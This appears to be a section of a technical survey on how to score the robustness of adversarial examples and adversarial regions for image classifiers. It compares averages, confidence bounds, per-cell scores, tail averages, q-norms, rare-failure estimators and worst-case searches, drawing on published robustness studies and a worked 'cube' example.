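| Does the attack fail on at most 1% of settings? | No | No |
| Does the attack work at the worst single setting? | No | No |
| Lowest success rate in any cell | 0% | 97.3% |
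| Mean failure rate in the worst 5% of cells | 54% | 2.7% |
| q-norm of the cells' failure rates, for q = 10 (explained below) | 0.70 | 0.027 |

Only the measures computed from cells distinguish the two regions. Researchers designed most of these measures to test classifiers, so they count the correct label as a success. To test an attack, a tester has to count the attacker's label as a success instead, and any other label as a failure.

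### A confidence bound corrects only sampling error

A lower confidence bound is a value that the true average exceeds with a chosen probability, usually 95%. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used this kind of guarantee to build universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a classifier when an attacker adds them to almost any image. They wanted patterns that would still work after a rotation or a change of contrast. If they test n random transformations, and

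n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

then the measured success rate lies within ψ of the true rate with probability at least 1 − φ. Setting both ψ and φ to 0.05 gives 738 transformations.

The formula is conservative because it has to hold for any success rate. At a success rate of 97.3%, about 20 of 738 draws from the cube would fail. The formula would then guarantee a success rate of at least 92.3%, while an exact binomial interval would start at 95.8%. More draws would bring both bounds closer to 97.3%, but neither depends on where the failures are.

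Xu and Singh count a transformation as a success only if the transformed pattern fools the classifier on more than a set share of images, so excellent results under one transformation cannot make up for poor results under another. But the final figure is still an average over transformations, and the guarantee covers only their tests with random noise, not those with rotation, scaling and similar changes.

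An average can also take a lot of computation to measure. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, found that estimates for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image to converge. They replace the sampling with a formula that takes less computation but still gives only an average. The formula treats the decision boundaries near an image as flat. With two labels, the share of noisy copies that keep their label is then Φ(d/σ), where d is the distance to the boundary and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

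Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, apply a confidence bound to a distribution of adversarial examples. Their attacker sees only the classifier's labels and looks for a noise distribution, centred on an altered image, whose samples fool the classifier with probability at least p. To check a candidate distribution, the attacker submits many random samples, counts the wrong labels and computes a lower confidence bound on the probability of fooling the classifier. The attacker then moves the centre towards the decision boundary to make the alteration smaller, while keeping the bound above p. New samples from the resulting distribution can be sent without testing them first.

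This guarantee is still about an average. With p = 90%, a tenth of the samples may fail, and those failures may all be in one region, for example beyond a flat decision boundary. But the average is the right measure for an attacker who sends random samples, because the attacker controls the sampling. It would be less useful if a defender could shift the samples, for example by filtering them before classification.

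### Scoring each cell separately

A stratified score divides a region into cells and gives the success rate in each. In the cube, the rate is 0% in 27 cells and 100% in 973.

Three draws per cell, or 3,000 in total, are enough to find the dead cells. Each of the 27 dead cells fails all three, while in the region with scattered failures, the chance that any cell fails all three is about 2%.

It takes more draws to guarantee that a cell is good. For 95% confidence in all 1,000 cells at once, the tester can accept a risk of only 0.05/1,000 in each. If all 100 draws in a cell succeed, its success rate is guaranteed to be at least 90.6%, and testing all the cells this way takes 100,000 draws. A tester can save effort by screening every cell with a few draws and then concentrating on the suspicious ones.

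The number of cells grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten divisions along each of the nine parameters in an operational envelope would give a billion cells. Cells can also be too coarse to reveal a dead region. A dead cube with sides of 0.05 inside one cell fills only an eighth of it, so the cell would still score 87.5%.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, also argue for reporting a distribution instead of one figure, but theirs is across images. For each image, they use a verifier to search for the largest L∞ limit within which the network provably keeps the correct label. On 11 of 12 MNIST networks, these limits fitted a log-normal distribution, in which a few very robust images pull the mean above the typical value.

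A tester could reverse this method by searching for the largest limit within which the attacker's label holds. For the altered image in the cat-and-dog example, that limit is 0.036. The distribution of these limits across adversarial regions would show how much the regions differ in size, but it would not locate weak parts within a region.

### Tail averages, tolerances and q-norms

A tail average is the mean over the worst part of a distribution. Financial analysts call it conditional value at risk. For the cube, a tester averages the failure rates of the worst 50 of the 1,000 cells. These are the 27 dead cells and 23 cells where the attack always works, so the tail average is 27/50, or 54%.

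Ranking single draws instead of cells would lose this information. Each draw counts as 0 or 1, so the worst 5% of draws would include all the failures, wherever they occurred, and the tail average would be 54% in both regions. Ranking cells has the smaller drawback of moving cells with unlucky draws to the top. With 100 draws per cell, the worst 50 cells of the scattered region would appear to fail about 6.5% of the time instead of 2.7%.

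Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a tail average to train classifiers. If F is the classifier's loss under a random perturbation, the mean over the worst 5% is the minimum over all values of a of

a + E[max(0, F − a)] / 0.05

A program can minimise this with gradients, without sorting the losses. If F is instead the failure rate of a random cell in the cube, the minimum is at a = 0 and equals 0.027/0.05, again 54%. A tail average of losses contains more information than a tail average of single results scored as 0 or 1, because a loss measures how wrong an answer is.

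Under their main measure, an image is probabilistically robust if a random perturbation makes the classifier wrong with probability at most ρ, the tolerance. By the equivalent test, an adversarial region passes if the attack fails on at most a share ρ of the settings. The cube passes at a tolerance of 5% but fails at 1%. Dimitrov and colleagues used the same kind of test for their boxes, with a 90% threshold that corresponds to a tolerance of 10%.

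For a single region, a tolerance is just a threshold on the average. The region can pass despite a dead corner if the corner is small enough, but the corner still affects a tail average at the same level. A strict tolerance also needs many samples. Robey and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per image, but with that many, an image with a true error rate of 3% would still pass a 1% tolerance about 19% of the time.

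Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a scale that runs continuously from the average to the worst case. The q-norm of a loss F over random perturbations is

‖F‖_q = (E[F^q])^(1/q)

At q = 1, the q-norm is the average. As q grows, large losses dominate and the q-norm approaches the maximum. For the cells of the cube, the q-norm is 0.027^(1/q), which rises from 0.027 at q = 1 to 0.16 at q = 2 and 0.70 at q = 10. In the scattered region, every cell has the same failure rate, so the q-norm stays at 0.027 for every q.

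The tester again has to use cells or a smooth loss, because F^q equals F when each result is counted as 0 or 1. The q-norm is then 0.027^(1/q) in both regions and gives no information beyond the average. Rice and colleagues state their result for smooth losses.

A suitable loss for an attack is −log P, where P is the target label's probability. In the earlier example with four poses, one search step lowered the average loss from 0.60 to 0.34, even though the attack then failed in one pose. The q-norm of the loss hardly changes at q = 2 but rises from 0.60 to 1.05 at q = 10, so a search that minimised the q-norm at q = 10 would reject the step.

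Random draws estimate a q-norm badly when q is large, because they rarely include the highest losses. Rice and colleagues use path sampling instead. They sample each perturbation with probability proportional to its original probability times its loss to the power t, and raise t from 0 to q, so the samples start from the original distribution and shift towards high losses. They then estimate the q-norm as the geometric mean of the losses over all the samples.

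The test used a standard CIFAR-10 network with small rotations, rescalings and crops, and horizontal flips. The average loss was 0.45. At q = 1,000, with 500 samples per image, random sampling gave 3.87 and path sampling gave 4.89. The highest losses found during the search averaged 5.63, so path sampling came closer to them, although the true worst case may be higher. The method cannot use results counted as 0 or 1, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

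### Estimating rare failures

A failure rate of 2.7% is easy to measure by random sampling, but at a rate of one in a million, a tester would need about 100 million draws to see 100 failures. Multi-level splitting breaks such a rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2019. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe their estimator as especially useful for classifiers that are rarely wrong.

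To use this method on an attack, a tester needs the margin by which the target label leads. The steps are as follows:

1. Draw a set of random transformations and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the smallest margins, and use the largest margin among them as a cut-off.
3. Copy these transformations until the set is full again, then move each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes its margin above the cut-off.
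4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the set has a margin below zero, meaning that the attack fails there.
5. Multiply the shares from all the rounds to get the failure probability.

Suppose the margin in the cube is the largest of the three parameters minus 0.3. The tenth of the settings with the smallest margins forms a corner cube with sides of 0.46. The attack fails on 27% of that cube, and 0.1 × 0.27 gives the correct failure rate of 0.027. For a failure rate of one in a million, six successive steps that each keep a tenth would be enough. The surviving transformations also show where the attack fails. However, the method depends on margins that shrink gradually towards the failures, so it can miss a pocket of failures with a sharp edge or get stuck in one of several pockets.

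Importance sampling draws more settings from a suspicious area, then weights each result to correct for this. Suppose a tester suspects the mildest corner of the cube and takes half the draws from a corner cube with sides of 0.4 and the other half from the whole region. About 22% of the draws now fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.12, so the estimate is still 2.7% on average, but the test needs a tenth as many draws as plain sampling for the same precision. If the failures were all outside the suspicious corner, each would have a weight of 2, and the test would need about twice as many draws as plain sampling.

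Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, developed a confidence bound for this kind of weighted estimate. To test a control system, they start from a set of initial conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe. Their program learns where a more realistic simulation fails, draws extra samples there and computes an upper limit on the failure rate. In a car-braking example, the failures lay in a small area near the edge of the set, much like the weak corners that Dimitrov and colleagues found.

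For a simulated quadrotor, the true failure rate was about 1.37%. With a million samples, the new method gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for a binomial bound. The learned failure area missed some failures, but the limit remained valid because most samples came from the original distribution.

The gain in precision is small, and the result is still a bound on an average. For an adversarial region, the map of failures would be more useful than the bound, because a tester could use it to choose which sub-regions to score separately.

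### Searching for the worst setting or sub-region

A tester can also search for a transformation that defeats the attack. In the cube, finding one takes 37 random draws on average. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no such transformation exists, since the search may have missed it. Tests by Engstrom and colleagues showed that gradient searches over rotations and shifts are particularly unreliable.

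The worst single setting is a severe measure, because one isolated failure counts as much as a whole cluster of failures. Searching for the worst sub-region of a fixed size avoids this. The result means little unless the tester also reports the size, because a larger sub-region averages the failures with more successes. The tester should also score the chosen sub-region again with fresh draws, since the search may have picked it partly because of unlucky draws.

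An attacker can use the same idea to repair weak parts of a region. The min-max attack of Wang and colleagues gives more weight to the transformations that currently cause the most trouble. Applied to cells, the attacker chooses an image x′ to maximise

min over w of Σᵢ wᵢ · sᵢ(x′)

where sᵢ is the success rate in cell i, or a smooth substitute for it, and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1.

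The limits on the weights determine what the attacker maximises. This is the average success rate if all the weights must be equal, and the success rate in the worst cell if the weights are free. With 1,000 cells and a limit of 1/50 on each weight, the attacker maximises the mean success rate over the worst 5% of cells. Raising the limit therefore moves the objective gradually from the average to the worst case. The earlier tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that the gains would be modest.

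AT-PR, a recent training method for classifiers, searches for whole adversarial regions. According to *PRBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, it attacks each training image from several starting points, selects the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region in which every point is adversarial, and trains the network on that example. Each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary adversarial training. An attacker could use the same selection step to find examples likely to survive small changes, but would still need a verifier to rule out failures between the sampled points.

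### Recent criticism of probabilistic measures

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object to measures that depend on a tolerance. A tester must choose the tolerance, κ, and a significance level, α, which is the accepted risk of passing an image that should fail. Mu and Lim argue that the result is hard to interpret, and that a tester can inflate a model's score by raising κ or α. The cube illustrates their objection, since it passes at a tolerance of 5% and fails at 1%, and neither result gives a reason to prefer one tolerance over the other. Mu and Lim also prefer exact binomial tests to approximations, which can be wrong for small samples and for rates close to 0 or 1.

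They propose tower robustness, the probability that a model correctly labels a random point near a random image. If P is the share of images that pass a statistical test with tolerance κ and significance level α, a lower bound on tower robustness is

(1 − κ)(P − α) / (1 + α)

Mu and Lim calculated bounds for six networks on MNIST and six on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, the network trained with Robey and colleagues' tail average had the highest lower bound, at over 90.6%. Ordinary adversarial training came second, at slightly above 80%.

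These bounds still depend on κ and α. With both at their default of 0.1, even a perfect model could not score above 74%, so the higher figures require smaller values. A poor choice can only loosen the bound, which makes these bounds better than scores that a tester can inflate.

A tester can also bound an average more simply by drawing one random point near each test image. If the model labels 94% of 10,000 such points correctly, the exact binomial interval starts at about 93.5%.

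Tower robustness is a cleaner average, but it loses information that a tolerance keeps. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 5% of the points around every image, while another is wrong on every point around 5% of the images and right on every point around the rest. Both have a tower robustness of 95%. With a tolerance of 1%, the first has a pass rate of 0% and the second has a pass rate of 95%.

Mu and Lim's suggestion to combine proofs with samples is more helpful for adversarial regions. In the cube, a perfect verifier could prove that the attack succeeds throughout a single box covering 70% of the settings. Suppose the tester then draws 100 settings from the remaining 30%, and the attack succeeds on 91 of them. The lower end of the binomial interval for that part is 83.6%, so the guaranteed average for the whole cube is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.836, or 95.1%. Without the proof, drawing 100 settings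 from the whole cube would give about 97 successes and a guarantee of only 91.5%. The proof also shows that any dead corner must lie in the part the verifier did not cover.

*PRBench* also shows how much it can matter whether a measure counts images that the classifier mislabels before any perturbation. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 trained models and left these images out, having noticed that Robey and colleagues' code included them. The table gives some of their results for a CIFAR-10 network under random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel. Multiplying accuracy on the original images by the pass rate gives the share of all test images that are both correctly classified and robust.

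| Training | Accuracy on original images | Pass rate at 1% tolerance, correct images only | Share of all images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0% |
| With a tail average | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 46.34% |

Adversarial training ranks first if the tester counts only the images that the classifier labels correctly before noise is added, and last if the tester counts all images. Counting only the correctly labelled images isolates the effect of the noise, while counting all of them shows how often the classifier is useful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", but this conclusion depends on leaving out the images that the classifier mislabels even without noise.

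Tests of attacks involve the same choice. The 95.5% average in the corner test covers only the 24 boxes that passed the threshold. Dimitrov and colleagues started from 50 pairs of an image and a wrong label, so the average excludes the 26 pairs without a qualifying box.

### Is a small failure probability acceptable?

Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the extra error that comes with worst-case robustness. In their model, two classes of data follow Gaussian distributions in d dimensions. The extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d if the classifier may fail on any fixed positive share of perturbations, but it does not shrink if the classifier may never fail. *PRBench* also argues for allowing some failures, on the practical grounds that many applications only need to keep the risk below an acceptable level.

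This reasoning suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, but it fails when an attacker can search for the rare perturbations that cause errors. On CIFAR-10, the classifier that Robey and colleagues trained passed at a 1% tolerance on 88.55% of images but classified only 0.71% correctly under attack. The standard network in *PRBench* correctly classified 97.64% of random perturbations of the images it had labelled correctly, but none of the test images under AutoAttack.

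Han and colleagues avoid the conflict by assigning worst-case robustness to security and average-case robustness to understanding and debugging models. Rice and colleagues argue that both extremes are flawed, because the worst case gives too much weight to failures that almost never occur, while an average can obscure small areas that still matter. An intermediate measure is a reasonable compromise for random conditions, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can target one particular failure.

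For an adversarial region, the roles are reversed, because the attack's failures help the defender. If the defender can fix a camera in the dead corner of the cube, the attack never works, despite its 97.3% average. If the attacker can choose where to place the object or when to show it, the attacker can avoid that corner and may succeed every time. The average predicts the success rate only if neither side controls the conditions and the test samples each condition as often as it occurs in use.

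Control also has limits, which suggest how large the cells should be. A fixed camera may hold its angle to within half a degree, so a weak corner 0.6 degrees wide could be useful to a defender, but a person holding a phone could not stay within it. A pocket that requires exact values for hundreds of pixels is even harder to use, because camera noise would move the image out of it. A tester can therefore roughly match each cell's width to how precisely someone could control that parameter, and report the lowest cell score alongside the average.
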